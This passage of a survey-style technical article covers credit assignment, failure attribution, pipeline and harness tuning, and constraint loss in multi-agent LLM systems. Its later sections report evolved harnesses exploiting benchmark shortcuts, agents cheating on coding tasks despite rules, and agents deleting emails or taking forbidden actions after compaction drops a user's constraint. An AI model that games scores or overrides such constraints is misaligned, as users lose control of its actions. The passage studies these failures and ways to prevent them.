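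The number of answers is the product of the three branching factors, so the computation required grows quickly with the number of stages. Mao and colleagues limited this by using only one path from each set of facts to update the models. They reported little extra time per training step and fewer steps overall. Branching happens only during training, so running the finished system takes no more computation than before.

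#### Normalizing the reward for each agent

In *Dr. MAS* (2026), Feng, Zheng and colleagues addressed a different weakness of shared rewards. Agents in a team may work on different parts of the task and in different runs, but standard GRPO compares all their rewards with one average. Suppose a team succeeds in 60% of its runs and calls its search agent only when a first attempt has gone badly. Runs with the search agent succeed 20% of the time. Measured against the team's average, the search agent's outputs get an advantage of about +0.8 after a success and −1.2 after a failure, or −0.8 on average. Training then pushes down the probability of most of its outputs, regardless of their quality. These pushes largely cancel over many samples, but they make individual updates larger and noisier.

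Dr. MAS uses the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the rewards from the steps in which agent $k$ was active. The search agent's advantages become +2 and −0.5, which average zero. Feng and colleagues proved that the single average multiplies the expected squared size of an agent's update by roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

This factor is only 1.3 in the example, but it would be 15 if the team as a whole succeeded 95% of the time. Large factors can cause sudden jumps that destabilize training.

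In tests, the change raised average accuracy over 16 attempts by 5.6% for a two-agent mathematics team and by 15.2% for a three-agent search team. It needs no extra runs, so it takes far less compute than counterfactual credit. However, it does not separate the agents' contributions. If a Thinker and a Solver each act once in every run, they have the same average reward, so the method reduces to ordinary GRPO and a free-riding Thinker would still receive the full reward.

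M-GRPO adapts the same basic algorithm to hierarchical teams. Most of this work still gives credit to agents or roles rather than to the messages they pass to each other. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) tagged 84 works and found only two that attached a training signal to individual messages. One of the two estimated what would have happened without the message. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trained a team to decide when to stop.

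### Finding the step at fault

Training uses averages over many runs, but a developer debugging a pipeline often has one failed run and a log of what each agent did, and wants to know where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this problem, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems on questions that required tools such as a web browser. The task is to name the agent at fault and the step of its "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

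People find this hard too. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs and marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, then settled these by discussion. Nobody reran the systems with corrections, so the labels record the experts' judgment of what a correction would have done.

Zhang and colleagues first tried simple methods with GPT-4o. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. Reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake it noticed was the best method for finding the right step, but it succeeded only 14.2% of the time. Without access to the correct answer, this method did worse than random guessing on the shorter logs. On the longest logs, with around 100 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

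#### Why the first visible error may not be the cause

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the information the team needed. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, which the table placed tenth. At step 19, the team answered five films instead of six. The error came from the comparison at step 16. The retrieval was sound and the final answer only repeated the wrong count, so blaming either would have sent a developer to the wrong component.

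The earliest mistake in a log can be the wrong one to blame, because a later agent may have corrected it. The decisive error may look reasonable at the time. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared numerical representations of the steps in failed runs and found that those of the decisive step were hard to tell apart from the rest. A step is often decisive because of how later steps used it.

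*FALAT* (Rafi, 2026) separates steps that introduce an error from steps that inherit one. *DCFA* (2026) distinguishes the decisive error both from a full list of mistakes and from the mistake that starts a chain of bad reasoning. A full list may help someone who wants to improve every agent, but it does not show which repair would have made the failed run succeed.

#### Results in 2026

The best methods of 2026 reconstruct how information moved through the run. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, start at the step where the failure became visible and trace back through the information that led to it. They also look for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress, because such a failure has no single wrong fact to trace. A model then judges, for each of up to four candidate steps, whether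 repairing it would have saved the run. Removing the loop search lowered accuracy on the shorter logs from 50.0% to 33.3%.

Their comparison gives the share of logs for which each method found the exact step:

| Method | Shorter logs (126) | Longer logs (58) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Model reads the whole log | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Model reads step by step | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| AgenTracer, a model trained for the task | 37.3% | 20.7% |
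| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |

Over all 184 logs, this comes to about 45%. Deng and colleagues found the exact step 52.7% of the time and the agent 72.3% of the time. Their method maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces their effects on later steps. The method mattered more than their use of a newer model, GLM-5.2, which found the exact step only 17.9% of the time when it simply read the whole log.

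That gap almost disappears when answers within three steps of the correct one are accepted. The simple reading then scored 68.5% and the method of Deng and colleagues 71.7%. With another model, the simple reading scored higher. A developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway may gain little from the more elaborate method, but an automatic repair needs the exact step.

Accuracy is higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, which plants known errors in runs. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text logs, compared with 69.7% when the same model was given the whole log to read. They named the correct type of error in only 41.0%. Planted errors may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones, so the original benchmark is probably a better guide to ordinary debugging.

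Some methods don't have a model reason through the log in words. Jin and colleagues trained a small network on a language model's internal activations as it processed successful and failed runs. The network beat the strongest method they compared it with by 5.7 percentage points on the shorter logs and 9.2 on the longer ones. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses the same signal for credit and blame by estimating a reward for every step and blaming the step with the lowest reward.

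### Replaying a run with one step corrected

A log records what happened after a decision, but not what would have happened after a different one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives an example in which you can't tell from the log even whether an action helped or hurt. An agent chooses between two search tools and always succeeds. A hidden condition, such as which server is working, determines its choice and takes each of its two values half the time. Perhaps the first tool would have worked every time and the second only when the agent chose it, or perhaps the reverse is true. Both possibilities produce identical logs, so no analysis of the logs can show which tool is better.

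An evaluator can get the missing comparison by replaying the run from just before the suspect step, substituting a corrected action and letting the system continue. This is the same calculation as a difference reward, with the correct action as the default. In the film example, the evaluator would put *Demon Slayer* into the comparison at step 16 and see whether the team then answered six.

One successful replay with a corrected step is weak evidence that the step caused the failure, because language models can give different outputs from the same starting point. The evaluator has to replay both the original and the corrected step several times. If the original runs succeed 40% of the time and the corrected ones 90%, the correction raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. If both succeed 90% of the time, the original failure was mostly bad luck after that step. The substituted action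 must also be one that the agent could have taken with the information it had, because inserting the final answer at any step would make that step look responsible for the failure.

Replaying a run with one step corrected requires restoring the state just before that step, which can be difficult. Zhang's survey distinguishes feeding the earlier text back into a model, restoring the model's exact internal state, and restoring the outside environment. Feeding the text back does not restore a deleted file or last week's version of a website. If the environment has changed, the result of the replay may reflect that change as well as the correction.

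Replay also shows that the term "decisive error" is ambiguous. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that once the mistake is corrected, the later actions adjust and are correct too. Jin and colleagues instead define it by letting the system continue from the correction, so it can make further mistakes. The two definitions give different results for the pipeline in which stages A and B were both broken. The fault in A is decisive under the first definition because it came earlier. Under the second, repairing either stage alone is not enough, so the run may have no decisive error. A developer would then have to test repairs in combination, as when computing a Shapley value.

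Several groups already use extra runs. AgenTracer creates training examples by replaying failures with corrections and by planting faults in successful runs. Other methods, including REFLECT and CausalFlow, replay a failed run with a step changed. The leading methods on Who&When, by Liao and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, instead have a model judge whether a repair would work. This takes less compute, but the benchmark can't measure how much accuracy is lost, because its labels are judgments of the same kind.

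Imperfect attributions can still be useful in aggregate. Zhang, Yin and colleagues added up the blame over all the failures of one five-agent system. Each of their three simple methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, despite finding the exact step less than a tenth of the time. Deng and colleagues tested their diagnoses more directly by giving them to Trace2Skill, a method that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis of the runs.

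## Tuning the components of a pipeline together

After engineers find the component at fault, they still have to find a better setting for it. Suppose the engineers of the company chatbot have ten candidate prompts for the model that writes search queries, four options for how many documents to retrieve, and ten candidate prompts for the reader. These combine into 400 versions of the chatbot, and testing each version on 50 questions would take 20,000 runs. A choice between three models for the reader would triple that number. Tuning methods have no gradient to follow toward a better combination, so they require another signal. Most of them use a few hundred to a few thousand runs.

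### Learning a reward for each component

Optimas, the method of Wu and colleagues, learns a local reward for each component, so that it can compare most candidate changes without running the whole pipeline. The rewards are meant to have a local–global alignment property. Let $x_k$ be the input to component $k$, let $y_k^+$ and $y_k^-$ be two outputs it might produce, and let $R$ be the system score. The property requires that

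$$r_k(x_k, y_k^+) \ge r_k(x_k, y_k^-) \implies \mathbb{E}[R \mid y_k^+] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y_k^-]$$

The expectation averages over random variation in the later components, whose settings stay fixed. A reward with this property is close to a factored objective, but the property only has to hold for the pipeline's current settings.

To train the reward for the chatbot's query writer, Optimas runs the pipeline as far as that component and samples two different queries for the same question. It then runs the retriever and the reader several times on each query and averages the final scores. If the first query leads to a correct answer 70% of the time and the second 40% of the time, the first becomes $y_k^+$. From many such pairs, Optimas trains the reward to minimize

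$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_k(x_k, y_k^+) - r_k(x_k, y_k^-)\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. If the better query's reward is higher by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the two rewards into the right order.

Optimas then chooses a component at random and improves it against its reward. For a prompt, a language model writes several candidates, and Optimas keeps the one whose outputs have the highest average reward. It adjusts model weights with reinforcement learning. For settings such as the choice of model, it samples options, favoring those with a high reward. It accepts a change only if the whole pipeline scores higher on a validation set, which had 20 examples in the experiments.

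After each accepted change, Optimas collects new pairs and refreshes the rewards. A query that worked well with the old retriever settings may work badly with the new ones, and the reader may start to receive documents unlike any in its reward's training data.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on five pipelines:

| Pipeline | Untuned | Best other tuning method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
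| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical retrieval (STaRK-Prime) | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Code generation (BigCodeBench) | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but its choice of baseline is inconsistent. For Amazon, the baseline is the untuned pipeline, although another method scored higher. For BigCodeBench, it is a tuning method that scored lower than the untuned pipeline. The average gain is about 10.6% when measured against the highest other score on each benchmark. Some of the gains also come from very few examples. Compared with the untuned pipeline, the tuned one made three more correct recommendations out of 99 on Amazon and solved between one and two more tasks out of 70 on BigCodeBench. The improvements on STaRK-Prime and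 HotpotQA are much clearer.

The learned rewards ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time on average. GPT-4o, which scored the same outputs with the help of 20 examples, ranked them correctly 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. A general model's score for an intermediate result may therefore be a poor guide to whether that result helps the rest of the pipeline.

Optimas used the equivalent of about 710 full runs per pipeline. On Amazon, it used 120 runs to train the first rewards, 100 to refresh them and 93 for validation, plus about six hours of GPU time to train model weights.

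### Settings that have to change together

Wu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, Optimas converges to a component-wise maximum, a configuration that no change to a single component can improve. Changing several components together might still improve it, as with the chatbot's new retriever and new reader.

The trap is deeper when each change does harm on its own. Suppose the chatbot's query writer can produce keywords (setting 1) or full sentences (setting 2). The retriever can match keywords (setting 1) or compare meanings (setting 2). The system scores are:

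| | Retriever matches keywords (1) | Retriever compares meanings (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword queries (1) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Full-sentence queries (2) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The pipeline starts at (1,1) with a score of 0.60. Changing only the queries lowers the score to 0.50, and changing only the retriever lowers it to 0.55. Optimas would reject both changes and stop, although making them together, at (2,2), raises the score to 0.75. More accurate local rewards would not help, because each change alone makes the current pipeline worse.

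The outcome also depends on chance. From (2,1), Optimas reaches 0.75 if it picks the retriever first, but if it picks the query writer first, it moves to (1,1) and gets stuck.

Testing changes in pairs would solve this example, but in a larger pipeline some improvements may need three or more changes at once. Wu and colleagues note that the lack of a guarantee is a general limitation of methods that improve one part at a time.

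### What other methods pass back

DSPy, the earliest of the widely used tools, dates from 2023. A developer writes the pipeline as a program, and an optimizer fills in the prompts. Its best-known optimizer, MIPROv2, tries combinations of instructions and worked examples for all the prompts, using previous final scores to choose the next combination. It can therefore test (2,2) directly, though the final score alone does not show why a combination failed.

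TextGrad uses a language model to criticize the final output, turn that criticism into comments on the earlier components, and rewrite their prompts accordingly. Despite the reference to gradients in its name, following the criticism is not guaranteed to raise the score. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, TextGrad left four of the five pipelines slightly or substantially worse than before tuning. The comparison was somewhat uneven because on Amazon, both TextGrad and DSPy tuned only the last of three components.

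Other methods train the models' weights. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (2025) introduces SysDPO, which extends direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, to whole pipelines. Users see only the final answer, so they can't say which of two search queries they prefer. The direct version of SysDPO therefore applies their preference to the intermediate outputs as well as the answer. A bad query that happened to precede a good answer then becomes more likely too, much as a shared reward reinforces every agent in a successful team. The proof that this version works assumes that the training data contains varied intermediate outputs. A second version samples the intermediate outputs when the data doesn't record them, and its guarantee assumes unlimited samples.

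*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines written feedback with an evolutionary search. GEPA runs the pipeline on a few examples and records what each component received and produced. It also collects any text the evaluation generates, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads all this and rewrites one component's prompt. If the score on those examples improves, the new version joins a pool of candidates and GEPA tests it on a larger validation set.

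For each validation example, GEPA finds the candidates that score highest. It drops those that another candidate matches or beats on every example, then picks one of the rest at random to continue from. A candidate with a low average can therefore be picked if it solves a problem that the others can't. This means GEPA could pass through (2,1) on the way to (2,2), although (2,1) would first have to score higher than its predecessor on the small sample.

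In one pipeline optimized with GEPA, a component writes a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. Its original prompt only asked for a query. The prompt that GEPA evolved explains that the query should find documents the first search missed, not paraphrase the question. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. The standard pipeline repeated the user's question as its second query and never found the page on the film producer George Litto in 128 attempts. With a harness that searched for the newly identified name instead, the system found the page in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

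Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA beat reinforcement learning by 6% on average over six tasks while using up to 35 times fewer runs. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 runs per task.

### Searching over whole harnesses

In 2026, several groups extended the search from prompts to the harness, meaning all the code around the model. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a folder containing the code, scores and full logs of every harness it has tried. The agent reads what it needs and writes a new harness. The system tests that harness on a set of practice tasks, called the search set, and adds the results to the folder. Because the agent can rewrite several components at once, it can escape traps like the one at (1,1). *WHALE* (2026) tunes the model's weights along with the harness.

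In one text classification experiment, the best harness reached 41.3% accuracy when the agent saw only code and scores, 38.7% when it also saw written summaries, and 56.7% when it could read the full logs. Lee and colleagues argue that summaries remove the details needed to trace a failure back to an earlier decision.

In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models try to improve harnesses for four kinds of task, and found a different pattern. The models requested full logs in only 7 of 180 runs, and the harnesses tended to improve less in runs where the models used a larger share of their actions to read evaluation output. This is weaker evidence than Lee and colleagues' experiment, because an agent may read more when it is already struggling. Still, the models may have been able to locate the failures from the scores for individual tasks alone.

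The next table compares the methods. Its run counts come from Wu and colleagues and from Chen's *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026). These counts are budgets the researchers chose, so they do not show the fewest runs each method needs.

| Method | What it changes | Signal | System runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSPy with MIPROv2 | Prompts, worked examples | Final score | 240 to 7,051 |
| TextGrad | Prompts and other text | Written criticism | 180 to 2,120 |
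| SysDPO | Model weights | Preferences between final outputs | Depends on the number of pairs |
| GEPA | Prompts | Score, logs and written feedback | 1,839 to 7,051 |
| Optimas | Prompts, weights, model choice, other settings | Learned reward for each component | 210 to 2,020 |
| Meta-Harness | All harness code | Code, scores and logs of every earlier version | About 60 harnesses, each run on the whole search set |

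### Comparisons with simpler methods

Chen tested whether the more elaborate methods are worth the extra resources they use. The control method shows a language model a few random training examples, has it write a prompt, and keeps whichever prompt scores best on validation data. It does not use logs or revise earlier prompts.

Across six tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, the untuned systems averaged 50.2%, MIPROv2 averaged 56.9%, and GEPA and the control both averaged 61.1%. The control used 55% fewer runs than GEPA and cost 32% less. With the smaller Qwen3-8B model, GEPA scored 62.5% and the control scored 62.1%.

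Despite the equal averages, the control was better at following precise instructions and protecting private information, while GEPA was better on HotpotQA, scoring 65.0% with GPT-4.1-mini compared with the control's 59.0%. Raising the control's budget to 6,120 runs narrowed that gap to 1.3 points. HotpotQA needs several searches and an answer that combines their results, so GEPA's lead fits the idea that logs help most when an error can start in any of several components. However, Chen did not isolate the effect of the logs, and most of the scores come from single tuning runs.

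Harness search has also had mixed results against simple alternatives. *AutoSaddler* (2026) compared its own method with GEPA and Meta-Harness on 112 held-out scenarios from GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants. The default agent succeeded 51.5% of the time. Harnesses from two runs of GEPA scored 47.9% and 50.6%, and those from two runs of Meta-Harness scored 51.5% and 51.2%. Only AutoSaddler improved on the default, with 60.7% and 58.6%.

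Harness search uses a lot of computation that could go into repeated attempts at each task instead. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with the same budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When the benchmark's tests were available to pick out a successful attempt, five independent attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of the tasks on average across three models, compared with 79.0% for five rounds of harness evolution.

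A better harness could still help on new tasks, where no tests are available. Wang and colleagues therefore evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to select the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The evolved harness and the original both averaged 63.2%.

The gains were clear in long games with unfamiliar rules. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 such games, letting an agent revise its harness as it played raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote tools for the game they were playing, such as one that compares successive frames. These games give steady feedback and leave much room for improvement. The experiment did not test whether the resulting harnesses work on other games.

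The room for improvement also depends on the starting harness. On GAIA, another assistant benchmark, Ursekar and colleagues found that searches closed 31% of the gap to a perfect score when they started from a stub that could do nothing, but only 2% when they started from a working research agent.

### Overfitting to the validation set

Every method that keeps the best-scoring of many candidates favors those that scored well by chance. Suppose 30 candidate prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and engineers test each on 20 examples. The standard error of each score is about 11 percentage points, so the best of the 30 will score around 82%, although it is no better than the others.

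Chen found much larger gaps. On an instruction-following task, the winning prompt for GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.7% on validation and 51.5% on the test. The validation set had about 30 examples and the search tried about 20 prompts, so luck alone can't explain the difference. The validation examples were probably easier too. On a mathematics task, more search raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

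The choice of examples also affects the result. When Chen used the first 15 validation problems from a mathematics competition, the selected prompt scored 46.0% on the test. With 15 problems chosen at random, it scored 55.3%.

Harness searches have the same problem. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the search's best validation score was higher than the final test score in 115 of 162 runs. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a harness that raised the mean score on four validation tasks from 0.375 to 0.725. The gain did not persist when the researchers reran the harness on a larger pool that included those tasks.

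*Self-Harness* (2026) reports better results. Scores rose for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, both on the tasks that guided the search and on separate tasks, in one case from 44.4% to 85.0%. But the system appears to have accepted a change only if it didn't lower the score on either set. If so, the separate tasks were used to select the harness and aren't an independent test.

### When the system score is wrong

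Tuning methods take the system score as given, so a component tuned toward a flawed score will inherit the flaw, even when its local reward agrees perfectly with the system score. In the HotpotQA pipeline, Optimas learned to reward short outputs because the score measured word overlap with short reference answers. Short outputs may suit users who want a brief answer, but the reward would still favor them if users wanted an explanation.

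Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured how much of the gain from harness search comes from such flaws. They compared each evolved harness with the original harness on an equal computing budget, and with a copy of the evolved harness without its detected shortcuts. Suppose a search raises the score from 40 to 80. The original harness scores 45 with the larger budget, and the evolved harness scores 50 without its shortcuts. Then 30 of the 40 points come from shortcuts, 5 from extra computation, and at most 5 from an improvement that might carry over to other tasks.

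In the 21 settings with a significant gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. An AI agent identified the shortcuts and a person reviewed them, so the split depends partly on judgment. The true share from shortcuts may be higher because some are hard to detect or remove.

One benchmark consisted of multiple-choice questions in advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and the option stating this was always the right answer. All three search methods that Ding and colleagues tested found the pattern and built it into the harness. With one small model, the evolved harness then correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained such an option, but only 22 of the 71 others.

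A held-out test does not expose this kind of shortcut, because the test questions contain the same pattern. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, one search produced a 503-line program that completed every task used in the search without calling the language model at all. It relied on fixed rules about where objects usually are and how the benchmark's instructions are worded. Harnesses like this also scored almost perfectly on the held-out tasks.

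The results were better on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems. Most of the gain there remained after Ding and colleagues subtracted the part due to shortcuts and extra computation, but two of the evolved harnesses did worse than the original on held-out problems. Across the benchmarks, choosing the harness by its validation score helped in 10 of 16 settings and hurt in the other 6.

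### Keeping the gains when the model changes

Developers replace models often, so a tuned pipeline may soon have to work with a model it wasn't tuned with. Ursekar and colleagues ran all 180 of their final harnesses with two such models. On three of the four benchmarks, every harness lost part of its gain. On the fourth, GAIA, the starting stub failed with every model, so any working harness counted as an improvement.

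Lee and colleagues had more success with a harness for mathematics, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search had not used. A harness that retrieves useful worked solutions may help many models, but one that corrects a particular model's habits will not. Similarly, the harnesses in *MemoHarness* (2026) transferred best to new tasks when the search had used long tasks with many tool calls, perhaps because those tasks teach general habits such as following instructions reliably. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that a difference between general-purpose harness products measured on one model does not carry over to another model.

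Tuning may also help stronger models less. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested four families of prompt optimizers, including GEPA, on eight tasks and found no statistically significant gain in accuracy with strong reasoning models. The optimizers fixed formatting errors but could not make up for missing knowledge or for answers that ran out of space. A prompt that raised an older model's score by correcting its formatting may therefore add nothing for a newer model that already formats its answers correctly.

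## Passing work, goals and constraints between stages

A well-tuned component can still fail if its input lacks something it needs. Suppose the experiment stage of the image-classifier pipeline has tested a new training method and hands its work to the analysis stage. The handoff should carry four things:

| What it carries | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The result | Accuracy rose from 88% to 90% | The analysis stage repeats the experiment |
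| The goal | Find out whether the new method caused the gain | It looks for the largest gain in the logs |
| The constraints in force | Do not tune on the test images | It tunes on them to get a clearer result |
| The evidence and its uncertainty | Logs of three runs that differ by up to 3 points | The paper presents chance variation as a finding |

Of the four, the result is usually the least likely to be lost, because it is stored in files. *Handoff Debt* (2026) tested what happens when one coding agent takes over another's unfinished task. When the second agent received only the code, it repeated tests and had to work out what the first agent had intended. Providing the full record of the first agent's actions avoided much of this, but in longer projects the record becomes too large to pass on. Notes are shorter, but they can omit crucial evidence, and the second agent may trust the first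 one's interpretation too much.

### What summaries leave out

Even a single agent has to pass work between stages when a session approaches the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness usually has a model summarize the session, then discards the original and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case study of a coding agent, treats a summary as a prediction of what the session will need later. For example, when the summary is written, there is no way to know that a failed run from the first hour will explain a strange result in the fifth.

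Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure how much knowledge survives in notes passed between agents. Agents almost always failed without the rules and almost always succeeded when given the designer's statement of them in at most 300 characters, so a note of that length could hold enough information to succeed. Liu then compared a single agent that played eight times and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each played once and passed on a 300-character note. All six models did worse in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what they gained from a full history. After eight games, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

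A new agent with the complete record did as well as the original, so changing the agent caused none of the loss. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writer could read the records of all earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Instructions to record evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little. Some rules take several games to work out, but each writer in the ordinary chain had seen only one game and the previous writer's guesses. A pipeline should therefore keep its full logs and write each new summary from them.

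Rules get lost more easily than work does. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The rules appeared only in the first message, so once the context was compacted into a summary, an agent had them only if the summary repeated them. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, although the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5.

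Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries kept 81% of the users' constraints. The summaries lost only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it was asked to build from its own files, but prohibitions leave no trace there. This also explains why the problem doesn't show up in benchmark scores. For the two models with the largest context windows, scores hardly depended on how often compaction occurred. However, losing the rules did not cause the cheating in these tests to start, because the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction.

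In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's behavior changed after its context was compacted into a summary. They asked the agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. It deleted none in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, when the user only asked it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and the summary had omitted the constraint in 28 of those 30. Restating the constraint after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

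In Wang and colleagues' larger test, summaries and other compaction methods kept 17% of constraints on average, far below the 81% in real coding sessions. The test mostly used smaller open models and inserted the constraints into long conversations about other things. These differences can't fully explain the gap, because no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in a set of coding tasks. Extracting the constraints into a separate list and attaching it to every summary raised retention above 90% in all three main scenarios.

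### Requirements that lose their force

An agent can disregard a constraint when the handoff note mentions it but doesn't present it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that a document needs security approval before anyone shares it. The next note describes the approval as a formality that can follow later. The agent that reads this note acknowledges that approval is missing but sends the document anyway.

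Sun and colleagues represent a blocking requirement with four fields: whether work must stop, what must happen first, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. When a note had been compressed several times, it weakened or lost the requirement 97.2% of the time, and the receiving agent took the forbidden action 31.9% of the time. Notes that deferred the matter to someone else weakened the requirement less often (76.7%) but led to the forbidden action about twice as often (60.8%).

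Restoring all four fields in a set of damaged notes cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. The instruction to stop mattered most. In a related test, adding it alone eliminated forbidden actions, while naming only the missing prerequisite left them at 73.4%. Telling the receiving agent to check for authorization reduced forbidden actions to 1.6% without repairing the notes. A correct final action therefore doesn't show that the note was intact, and the next agent to read the same note may not check for authorization. The tasks were synthetic, and the receiving agents had instructions to treat caveats in the notes as non-blocking, so more suspicious agents would probably have lower failure rates.

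Long-term memory can also lose constraints. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of systems that merge old memories to save space. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging kept a claim but dropped the limits that its source had placed on its use. Storing each memory with a label recording its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

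### Guesses and conflicting versions

A receiver often fills a gap with an assumption about what another agent knows or needs. In one failed run described in *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026), a supervising agent worked with account passwords when the agent for the music service needed an access token. In another, a programming agent wrote a time in hours and minutes for a scheduler that accepts only a whole hour. Ishfaq and Melo coded 242 runs labelled as misalignment between agents under the MAST failure taxonomy, but in only 39 did the problem clearly result from one agent misjudging what another knew or needed.

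Two agents can also work from different versions of the facts. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues studied over 2,500 runs in which agents had private files and often worked for different people or organizations. Lead agents filed their final reports before others had replied. Some reported that a document had not been provided when an agent they had never contacted had it. Agents dropped or changed price ceilings and approval requirements when delegating tasks, and the two sides of an agreement sometimes filed different terms. The agents had no shared workspace, so giving every component of a pipeline access to the same records should prevent some of these failures.

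Shared records help only if they are current. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, memory stores that only add entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while stores that revoked the contradicted entries stayed accurate.

### A theorem about missing information

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition for when missing information makes a reliable choice impossible. Let $x$ be a possible state of the world, $\Omega(x)$ what the component receives in that state, and $C(x)$ the set of valid actions. A component that chooses on the basis of what it receives can always act validly if and only if, for every input $y$ it might receive,

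$$\bigcap_{x \,:\, \Omega(x) = y} C(x) \neq \emptyset$$

A component with a fixed rule can always take a valid action if and only if all the situations that look the same to it have at least one valid action in common. It does the same thing in all of those situations, so its action has to be valid in each of them. Conversely, if each group of look-alike situations shares a valid action, the component can take that action in every situation in the group.

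For example, suppose the analysis stage receives only the sentence "accuracy rose from 88% to 90%". It should report the gain if the experiment stage kept the test images separate, and withhold it if the experiment stage tuned on them. The message is the same in both cases and no action is right in both, so even a perfect reasoner will be wrong in one of them. But if the analysis stage may ask for the logs before deciding, asking is right in both cases and the condition holds.

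The theorem also holds for components that choose at random. If $k$ situations look the same to a component and no action is valid in more than one of them, its probabilities of success in those situations add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it succeeds with probability $1/k$ or less. This is a worst-case limit. If 95% of experiments keep the test images separate, an analysis stage that always reports the gain will be right 95% of the time, but it can't identify the 5% of cases where it is wrong. Distinguishing the $k$ situations takes at least $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ bits of information, which is a single yes or no in this example.

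It also follows that agents can't produce a fact none of them received just by talking to each other. But in most of the handoff losses described above, an earlier stage had the fact, so passing it on or letting the later stage look it up can fix the problem.

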